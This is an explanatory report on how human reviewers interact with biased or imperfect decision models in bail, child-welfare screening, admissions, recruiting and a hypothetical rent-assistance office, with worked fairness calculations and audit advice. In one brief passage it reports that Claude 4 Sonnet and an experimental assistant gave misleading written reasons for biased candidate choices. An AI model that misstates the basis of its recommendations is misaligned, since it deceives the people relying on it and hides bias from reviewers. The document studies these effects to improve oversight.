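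Vaithianathan helped build the tools in both Colorado and Allegheny, and co-wrote the technical account in Allegheny County's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). An independent team should therefore repeat the Allegheny analysis, though Vaithianathan's involvement is no reason to dismiss the results.

### A partly arbitrary admissions score

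A score can also be unfair to an individual without favouring any group, because another model would have given that person a different score. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested whether such differences affect admission to a selective American university. They trained two similarly accurate models, one on a single year of past applications and the other on two years. The models put 73% of the 19,545 applicants in different tenths of the ranking, usually only one or two tenths apart. Admissions officers saw one model's score for each applicant, chosen at random.

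Where the models disagreed, showing officers the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to +1.1. Lee and colleagues conclude that officers' decisions barely depended on which score they saw. The data rule out as much copying as in the hiring experiment. But the effect could still matter to applicants, because only about 4% of these applicants got in, and an effect at the upper end of the interval would raise someone's chances by more than a quarter.

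The officers used the score mainly to decide which applications to read early or look at again, and no cut-off excluded anyone. They also had essays and recommendation letters, and the models did not use the letters. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about an office where a score below 70 means a recommended refusal.

### When overrides favour one group

Experienced reviewers do override recommendations, but their overrides don't always help the people a model has misjudged. Kentucky's bail scores came with a default recommendation for each defendant. According to research by Albright that Lee and colleagues summarise, judges imposed harsher terms than the default more often on Black defendants than on comparable white ones. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high risk scores. Judges in both states overrode recommendations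 selectively, though many people would object only to the pattern in Kentucky.

Grimon and Mills cite Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's research on bail both as an example of questionable overrides and as evidence that judges can consider facts an algorithm lacks, such as a defendant's mental health, addictions and finances. None of these court studies assigned scores to cases at random.

Call screeners in Allegheny seem to have used their discretion well. A technical fault once caused the tool to show incorrect scores, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners were less likely to follow these than correct ones, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. Cheng and colleagues estimated that following the tool alone would have produced a 20% racial gap in investigations, compared with 9% for the screeners' actual decisions. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that this comparison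 is hypothetical, because the county never meant the tool to decide alone.

### Why the results differ

Differences in the reviewers' own gap explain much of the apparent conflict. Wilson's participants had almost no gap for high-status jobs, so a biased system could only widen it. Colorado's teams had a very large gap among low-risk children, so even a flawed score could narrow it. The two experiments would be consistent if the same reviewers did badly with a biased model and better with one less biased than themselves.

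Wilson's participants resisted severe bias a little and moderate bias not at all, but severe bias still produced the most unequal results. Moderate bias may be more dangerous in practice because nobody notices it. The field studies don't show whether this is true, since nobody knows exactly how biased their tools were. The tools left out race, but a family's past contact with an agency can reflect earlier discrimination.

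Having information that the model lacks seems to matter more. The professionals in Gaudeul's experiment saw the same six facts as the generic model, so they had no new evidence for correcting it. Colorado's teams had the new allegation, and admissions officers had letters. Allegheny's screeners could also look at the records behind a wrong score. A caseworker who reads a tenant's letter and payslips is in a similar position, but one who sees only the agent's summary is closer to Wilson's participants.

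Expertise alone doesn't solve the problem. The generic model influenced professionals too, and Kentucky's judges were experts. What looks like expertise in the field may partly be access to better information or the chance to discuss a case with colleagues.

Time pressure is a plausible cause, but these experiments neither confirm it nor rule it out. Wilson's participants had about a minute for each qualified résumé, and nobody tested whether ten minutes would have changed the results. Colorado's workers also had to decide within minutes, but they worked in teams and divided up the searches.

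Incentives can discourage reviewers from resisting a biased recommendation. In Gaudeul's experiment, most participants would have earned more by following either model than they did by using their own judgement, so anyone who resisted the discriminatory model was likely to lose money. In follow-up interviews, professionals said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Rewarding accurate decisions protects applicants only when the biased recommendations are also inaccurate.

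Reviewers can also correct a biased recommendation more easily when they can check the right answer. Nobody can show that one of two equally good résumés is the wrong choice, and admissions officers have no agreed standard either. In Allegheny, screeners did not learn what later happened to the families. A caseworker reviewing rent assistance, however, can find some mistakes by comparing a payslip with the income limit. A cleaner's notebook of cash payments is harder to verify, so the caseworker may rely more on the model's recommendation.

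No experiment has varied all of these conditions together, so their relative importance is a matter of judgement. But an office can at least give its reviewers the information and time that the laboratory participants lacked.

### Changes to what reviewers see and do

Researchers have also tried to make reviewers less influenced by a biased model. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, showing people a chart of the model's racial bias while they decided on parole. The table compares this approach with changes tested in the studies above.

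| Change | Agreement with the model | Differences between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Chart of the model's bias | No clear change | Gaps shrank, but luck could explain this |
| Warning that the model may discriminate | Same as for a model described as fair | Choices still moved towards the favoured groups |
| Model without sex or nationality | Same as for the model with them | The gap by sex disappeared, but not the one by nationality |
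| A reason for each recommendation | No clear change | Later choices moved against the model's bias |
| Exercise on unconscious bias | Not reported separately | Choices may have become less stereotyped |
| Investigation by default at high risk | More high-risk investigations | The racial gap in investigations narrowed |

In the experiments that measured how often reviewers agreed with the recommendation, that rate hardly changed, even when the group results did. An office therefore can't tell from its override rate whether a new screen or procedure has made decisions fairer.

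Daish and colleagues recruited 48 people with no special expertise and gave them parole cases adapted from the COMPAS records. Each person made 8 decisions alone, 16 with AI recommendations, and 32 with both recommendations and a bias chart. The recommendations were right half the time and favoured no group. A random number generator produced the charts, so they contained no real information about the recommendations.

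For each participant, the researchers measured the difference in accuracy between Black and white parole candidates. The average difference fell from 27 points without AI to 17 with recommendations and 11 with the chart. But they ignored which race each person judged more accurately, so luck alone would produce a positive gap, and it produces a larger one when people make fewer decisions. If someone is right 60% of the time for both races and judges n candidates of each, the average gap from luck is roughly

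**0.8 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / n).**

With 4, 8 and 16 candidates of each race, this gives about 28, 20 and 14 points. The measured gaps were no larger than these, so the decline doesn't show that anyone became fairer. Daish and colleagues report a simulation in which varying the number of questions made no significant difference, but that is hard to reconcile with this calculation. A fair comparison would give people the same number of cases in each condition.

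Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%, and agreement with the recommendations went from 59% to 57%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Participants also found the system harder to use with the chart, so an office that adopted it would accept that drawback without good evidence of a benefit.

**Warnings.** Gaudeul and colleagues told everyone who used the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also displayed the model's grade for each characteristic, including a plus for men and a minus for women. Participants' choices still shifted towards men, so the warning was not enough to prevent the shift. Because all users of this model received the warning, the experiment can't show whether they would have discriminated more without it.

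Participants later asked for better guidance on when to override. A caseworker who is warned that "this model may discriminate" still doesn't know which of the 20 refusals on her desk are wrong. A more specific instruction, such as to check every refusal based on irregular income against bank statements, might work better, but the experiment did not include one.

Half of Kuhl and Bush's participants saw a short reason for each recommendation, for example that the assistant would have recommended candidate B if B's education had been better. When the two candidates were a man and a woman, these reasons were false, because the assistant always chose the favoured sex and better education would not have changed its choice. Claude 4 Sonnet's written reasons were similarly misleading in the résumé tests.

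The false reasons did not significantly change how often people followed the assistant, but they did affect the last 20 decisions, which people made without the assistant. In those decisions, people who had seen no reasons leaned towards the sex the assistant had favoured, while those who had seen reasons leaned towards the other. Kuhl and Bush suggest that the reasons provoked a reaction against the assistant, perhaps because people partly sensed the bias.

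This result comes from only 130 people in four groups, because the researchers counted only choices between candidates with equal total scores. It should be repeated before anyone relies on it. Even if it holds, replacing a bias towards men with one towards women does not solve the problem. The drift among people who saw no reasons may matter more to an office, because switching off a biased model might not immediately undo its influence on caseworkers.

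Wilson and colleagues had some participants take an implicit association test before screening résumés. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures when, for instance, white faces share a key with high-status words. Employers use similar exercises in unconscious bias training.

People who took the test first were about 13% more likely to favour Black or Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs. For low-status jobs, preference for Asian candidates fell by about the same amount. Taking the test seems to have pushed choices away from stereotypes, which doesn't always help a minority group. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. The result doesn't show that the test made anyone better at resisting a biased recommendation.

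**Defaults.** Allegheny's rule for high-risk reports is the only change in the table with evidence from real decisions. It works by limiting discretion. Screeners who would have investigated only some of the families with the same score now need a supervisor's approval to make an exception. Differences between individual screeners also shrank after the county introduced the tool. Kentucky's judges had a default too, but they were free to depart from it and did so unequally. Allegheny's approval requirement may explain part of the difference, though the courts and the child-protection agency differ in many other ways.

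A default also gives a biased model more influence over decisions. If the housing office made refusal the default for scores below 70 and required a supervisor to approve every exception, caseworkers would find it harder to help a tenant the model had misjudged. The office could instead require a second signature for refusals.

**Judging before seeing the recommendation.** One safeguard is to have caseworkers make their own decision before they see the recommendation, so they can't copy it. Wilson's participants did their first screening without AI, but the later screenings had new candidates, so the study didn't test this safeguard. In Colorado, teams heard the whole allegation before anyone looked up the score, and Allegheny's screeners also reviewed the report first. That order may have helped, but neither study compared it with the reverse.

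The safeguard takes time, because the caseworker has to read the file properly before she gets help from the model. She may also abandon a correct first answer once she sees the recommendation. If the office stores her first and final answers, it can check whether the recommendation changes her answer more often for tenants in one group than in the other.

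## Measuring the combined result of model and reviewer

A model and a caseworker both shape the decision a tenant receives, so testing them separately can give a wrong idea of how her group fares. An office needs to measure the final decisions, then find out how much the model and the caseworkers each contributed to any gap between groups.

### How the error rates combine

In the rent-assistance example, the model recommends approving 80% of qualified tenants and 20% of unqualified ones in both groups, and caseworkers see every recommended refusal. Suppose they now reverse 50% of the wrongful refusals in group A and 30% in group B. They also make some new mistakes by reversing 5% of the rightful refusals in each group. The final rates are

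**final TPR = TPR + (1 − TPR) × share of wrongful refusals reversed**

**final FPR = FPR + (1 − FPR) × share of rightful refusals reversed.**

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals reversed | 60 of 120 | 18 of 60 |
| Rightful refusals reversed | 16 of 320 | 28 of 560 |
| Final true positive rate | 80% + 20% × 50% = 90% | 80% + 20% × 30% = 86% |
| Final false positive rate | 20% + 80% × 5% = 24% | 20% + 80% × 5% = 24% |

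The model has equal error rates, but the final decisions have a four-point gap among qualified tenants. An auditor who compared only false positive rates would miss that gap.

If caseworkers see only some refusals, the office multiplies the reversal rate by the share they see. If only half of B's wrongful refusals reached a caseworker, the 30% reversal rate would become 15% and B's final true positive rate would be 83%. If caseworkers also check approvals, the office has to subtract any approvals they overturn.

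A model and reviewers that each treat two groups unequally can also produce equal final decisions. Suppose another model approves 80% of qualified tenants in A but only 70% in B. Caseworkers who know about this weakness reverse half of the wrongful refusals in A and two-thirds in B, so the final approval rate for qualified tenants is 90% in both groups. If engineers then raise the model's rate for B to 80% and the caseworkers keep reversing the same shares of wrongful refusals, B's final rate rises to about 93%. More qualified tenants get help, but equalising the model's approval rates has created a gap between the final rates.

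Overall accuracy is just as hard to predict from the separate results of the model and the reviewer. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) gives an example with two equally common kinds of case. The figures measure error, so lower is better.

| | People alone | Model alone | People trust the model on the wrong cases | People trust the model on the right cases |
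|---|---|---|---|---|
| First kind of case | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Second kind of case | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.53 |

The same people and the same model can do worse together than either would alone, or nearly as well as the model alone. In another example, the strengths of the people and the model differ more, and the combination beats both, with an average error of 0.45. But error rises from 0.35 to 0.46 on the cases that people handled well by themselves.

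Donahue and colleagues show a general problem with combining people and models, assuming that the combined error on each kind of case lies between the person's and the model's. The combination can beat the model on average only if people are better than the model at some kind of case. Unless people ignore the model completely on those cases, it will make their decisions worse. If most of those cases come from one group, that group gets worse decisions than people would have made alone, even though the average improves.

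### A recruiting platform, stage by stage

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) measured each stage separately at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Jobindex's recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact about 23 people per job. Since 2023, a model has first shown them a list of 100 suggested candidates, which they can use or skip before searching for themselves. The study covers 58,765 jobs over 27 months.

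The measure is like an impact ratio, but it always divides women's selection rate by men's, so it can exceed 1. It counts everyone whose CV was online.

| Candidates | Women-to-men ratio |
|---|---|
| The model's full list of 100 | 0.64 |
| The model's top picks, as many as the recruiter contacted | 0.70 |
| Contacted from the model's list | 0.79 |
| Contacted after a later manual search | 0.88 |
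| Contacted from the list or the later search | 0.85 |
| Contacted when the recruiter skipped the list | 0.81 |

Recruiters partly corrected the model. For jobs where they used the list, the ratio was 0.66 among listed candidates and 0.79 among those they contacted from it, so they contacted listed women at about 1.2 times the rate of listed men (0.79 / 0.66). A test of the recruiters alone would have shown that they favoured women, even though women on the platform were still less likely than men to be contacted by recruiters.

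Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and the model together produce the fairest lists, because 0.85 is higher than 0.81. The evidence for this is weaker than for the partial correction, because recruiters chose when to use the list, often according to how difficult the job seemed and which industry it was in. The model's own top picks had a ratio of 0.71 for the jobs where recruiters used the list, and the reported averages imply roughly 0.68 for the others. The two sets of jobs therefore differed before any recruiter had chosen a candidate, and this could explain much of the 0.04 difference in the final ratios. (The paper's text gives that difference as 0.063, which doesn't match its own averages.)

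The ratios also compare women and men across the whole database, not among candidates qualified for each job. Within single fields, the ratio for contacted candidates ranged from 0.37 in telecommunications to 3.19 in hairdressing and personal care, so an overall ratio near 1 could hide large gaps in both directions. Jobindex doesn't learn whom the employers hire, so the ratios don't cover the final outcome.

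### Showing the recommendation at random

An office can avoid the problem of reviewers choosing when to use the model by randomly selecting which cases come with a recommendation. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, did this in a criminal court in Dane County, Wisconsin. They tested the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal history, but not race or sex, to score arrested people on their risk of missing court or committing a new crime. Court staff gave the judge a printout with the scores and a recommendation in even-numbered cases, and the judge decided without them in odd-numbered cases.

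The judge could release someone on a signed promise to return or require cash bail. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, give the counts for 1,891 first arrests, from which these percentages follow:

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Judge agreed with the recommendation | 70% | 76% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25% | 26% |
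| Recommendation was cash bail, judge released | 195 of 344 (57%) | 162 of 335 (48%) |
| Recommendation was release, judge required cash bail | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |

The judge's decisions matched 70% of the recommendations when the judge had not seen them and 76% when the judge had. The 76% rate alone is therefore a poor measure of the recommendations' influence, because seeing them raised agreement by only about six points. The recommendations made the judge stricter in some cases and more lenient in others, and these changes nearly cancelled out in the overall use of cash bail.

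The effect may also have differed by sex. With the recommendation, release without cash bail rose from 79% to 84% for women and fell from 74% to 72% for men. Imai and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, which is about right, since chance alone would produce a difference this large between the two changes about one time in seven. Among men, the gap between white and non-white defendants hardly changed.

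The same tool had a clearer effect in Utah. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a trial of 9,855 cases there, in which judges decided from paper files without a hearing. Judges released 18% of people without cash bail when they didn't see the assessment, and 24% when they did. The tool was stricter than the judge in Wisconsin but more lenient than the judges in Utah, so results from one court may not apply to another. Utah judges who saw a recommendation against cash bail still required it 72% of the time.

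### When some outcomes are never seen

Because of selective labels, nobody can count the defendants who faced cash bail but would have stayed out of trouble if released. But Ben-Michael and colleagues show that a randomised trial can measure how much that number changes.

The two halves of the trial should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released. The judge either releases these people, which the court can observe, or needlessly requires bail, which it can't. If one share goes up, the other must go down by the same amount:

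**change in needless bail = −(change in successful releases).**

In Wisconsin, 52.4% of defendants were released and had no recorded new crime when the judge didn't see the recommendation, compared with 53.1% when the judge did. Needless bail therefore fell by about 0.7 percentage points, although its starting rate is unknown. Releases followed by a new crime also fell, from 22.4% to 21.3%. In total, mistakes fell by about 1.7 points, but the margin of error on this simple comparison is about seven points. Ben-Michael and colleagues used interim data and a more elaborate estimate, and found no significant improvement overall, by race or by sex.

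The method assumes that a recommendation affects defendants only through the judge's decision. This assumption could fail if a judge told defendants their risk scores and they behaved differently as a result.

The housing office could use the same reasoning to compare true positive rates, even though it never learns which refused tenants qualified. Suppose caseworkers decide 10,000 applications from group B, with the model's recommendation visible for a random half. Of the tenants they approve, 1,200 later prove to be qualified in the half with the recommendation hidden, and 1,290 in the half with it visible. Because both halves contain about the same number of qualified tenants, the recommendation raises the true positive rate by about 7.5% in relative terms (1,290 / 1,200). The office can't tell whether the rate rose from 80% to 86% or from 40% to 43%, but it can check whether the relative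 change is similar for group A.

The office can measure what caseworkers add to the model by comparing the final decision in each case with the model's recommendation. If caseworkers see only the cases the model would refuse, the only change they can make is to approve some of them. The office can later check whether the tenants it paid were qualified. In the example at the start of this section, it would find that caseworkers had approved 60 qualified and 16 unqualified tenants in A, and 18 qualified and 28 unqualified tenants in B. It would not know that they had missed another 60 qualified tenants in A and 42 in B.

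When reviewers can change decisions in both directions, the comparison usually gives a range instead of a single figure. In Wisconsin, the range was narrow enough to show that following the tool automatically would have led to more needless bail than the judge's decisions did. The judge avoided some of the tool's mistakes, but the tool did not measurably improve the judge's decisions.

### Reviewers who change with experience

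Raji and Liu (2025) report in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that the Wisconsin trial had only one judge, who saw the assessment in about half of the cases. They argue that the judge might have responded differently to seeing it every time. Someone who wants to decide consistently may ignore advice that comes only half the time. Reviewers may also stop responding after too many high-risk warnings, or trust a tool less once they have seen it make mistakes.

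*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews evidence from courts, including those in Virginia, where the effect of sentencing recommendations shrank over time. A short trial there could have overstated the long-term effect.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define separate effects for new users, experienced users and people who lose access. Suppose caseworkers' accuracy on group B's files is as follows:

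| Caseworkers' access to the model | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 80% |
| Using it for the first time | 86% |
| Have used it for six months | 82% |
| Have just lost it after six months | 77% |

The *immediate effect* is a gain of six points. The *habituation effect*, which comes from repeated use, is a loss of four points, leaving an overall gain of two. The *skilling effect* is a loss of three points, because people who lose the model do worse than people who never had it. An office that tested the model for a week would measure only the six-point gain.

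A trial that randomises case by case can't easily separate these effects, and it can also get the overall effect wrong. Suppose constant use makes caseworkers 20 points more likely to follow a model that is right 80% of the time. Each extra point of agreement adds 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points of accuracy, so the habit of following the model adds 12 points. In one pattern that Wang and Baiocchi consider, caseworkers who see the recommendation half the time develop only half the habit, so the trial would miss six of those 12 points.

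The habit could also widen a gap between groups. If the model is right for 90% of group A's cases and 70% of group B's, the same growth in agreement adds 16 points of accuracy for A but only 8 for B. Only half of that difference would appear in a trial that showed recommendations half the time.

Their solution is to randomise reviewers instead of cases. Some reviewers always have the model, some never do, and the rest start or stop using it at different times. Comparing these groups on the same date separates the effects of experience from those of other changes, such as a new kind of applicant.

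This design needs far more reviewers than most offices have. In one set of simulations where automation bias grew over time, it needed at least about 175 reviewers to estimate the overall effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation when the bias was strong, and more than 3,600 when it was weak. A housing office with a dozen caseworkers could instead keep hiding the recommendation on a small random share of cases indefinitely. If decisions on those cases got worse while the mix of applicants stayed the same, the caseworkers might be losing their skills.

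### What to record and compare

For each case, the office should store the model version, its recommendation, whether the caseworker saw it, who reviewed the file, both of the caseworker's answers, the dates of each step and the result of any appeal. It can keep applicants' group membership in a separate file that caseworkers can't open. It can then compare these figures between groups:

| Figure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
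|---|---|---|
| Routing rate | One group goes to review more often | It also rises when fewer of a group's applicants qualify |
| Waiting time | One group waits longer | An average of closed cases leaves out people still waiting |
| Refusals changed to approvals | Caseworkers rescue one group more often | A group with more wrongful refusals should have more changes |
| Approvals changed to refusals | Caseworkers take help away from one group more often | It is always zero if caseworkers never see approvals |
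| Results on seeded cases | Caseworkers miss more mistakes in one group | The cases may be too easy or look like a test |
| Appeals and reversals | Mistakes survive the review | Many people with good cases never appeal |

**Overrides.** In the example, caseworkers changed 17% of recommended refusals in group A (76 of 440) and 7% in group B (46 of 620). Most of this difference arises because a smaller share of B's refusals were wrong. If caseworkers had reversed half of the wrongful refusals in both groups, B's override rate would still have been only 9%, so unfairness accounts for only about two points of the difference.

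Results also vary between reviewers. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 bail judges in which some outperformed the algorithm when they overrode it. Others did worse, partly because they were too ready to jail people with an out-of-state address. An office that looked only at the average across its reviewers would miss these differences.

A **seeded case** is a file with a known correct decision that a manager slips into the caseworkers' normal queue. The office can use these cases to estimate directly what share of wrongful refusals caseworkers catch. It can also give the same file to different caseworkers under names that suggest different groups, which applies the matched-application test to the caseworkers rather than the model. The seeded cases should include rightful refusals too, or a caseworker who approved everyone would get a perfect score.

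The office would need about 90 wrongful refusals for each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between reversal rates of 50% and 30%. At 15 minutes a file, those 180 reviews would take 45 hours, plus the time for reviewing the rightful refusals. A dozen caseworkers could do this over a few months. If the mistakes in the test files are more obvious than real ones, or caseworkers recognise the files and take extra care, the results will overstate how often caseworkers reverse wrongful refusals.

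Suppose 30% of wrongly refused tenants in group A appeal, but only 10% of those in group B. In both groups, 5% of rightly refused tenants appeal. Suppose also that the appeal panel decides every case correctly.

| After the caseworkers' review | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 364 | 574 |
| Wrongful refusals | 60 | 42 |
| Appeals | 33 | 31 |
| Successful appeals | 18 (55%) | 4 (13%) |
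| Qualified tenants who still get no help | 42 of 600 (7%) | 38 of 300 (13%) |

A qualified tenant in group B is nearly twice as likely as one in group A to end up without help, though a manager might conclude from the appeal success rates that the office makes far more mistakes about group A. Like reviews on request, the appeals have widened the gap in true positive rates, from four points to almost six. To find the qualified tenants who didn't appeal, the office has to re-examine a random sample of unchallenged refusals.

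**Waiting times.** The office should report what share of each group is still waiting after, say, 30 days. The average wait for closed cases can fall while the backlog grows, if caseworkers finish the easy files first.

If the office compares six figures between two groups every month, it makes 72 comparisons a year, and a few are likely to look significant by chance. The office could choose one main measure in advance, such as the final true positive rate estimated from re-examined refusals, and use the other figures to find the cause when that measure differs between the groups.
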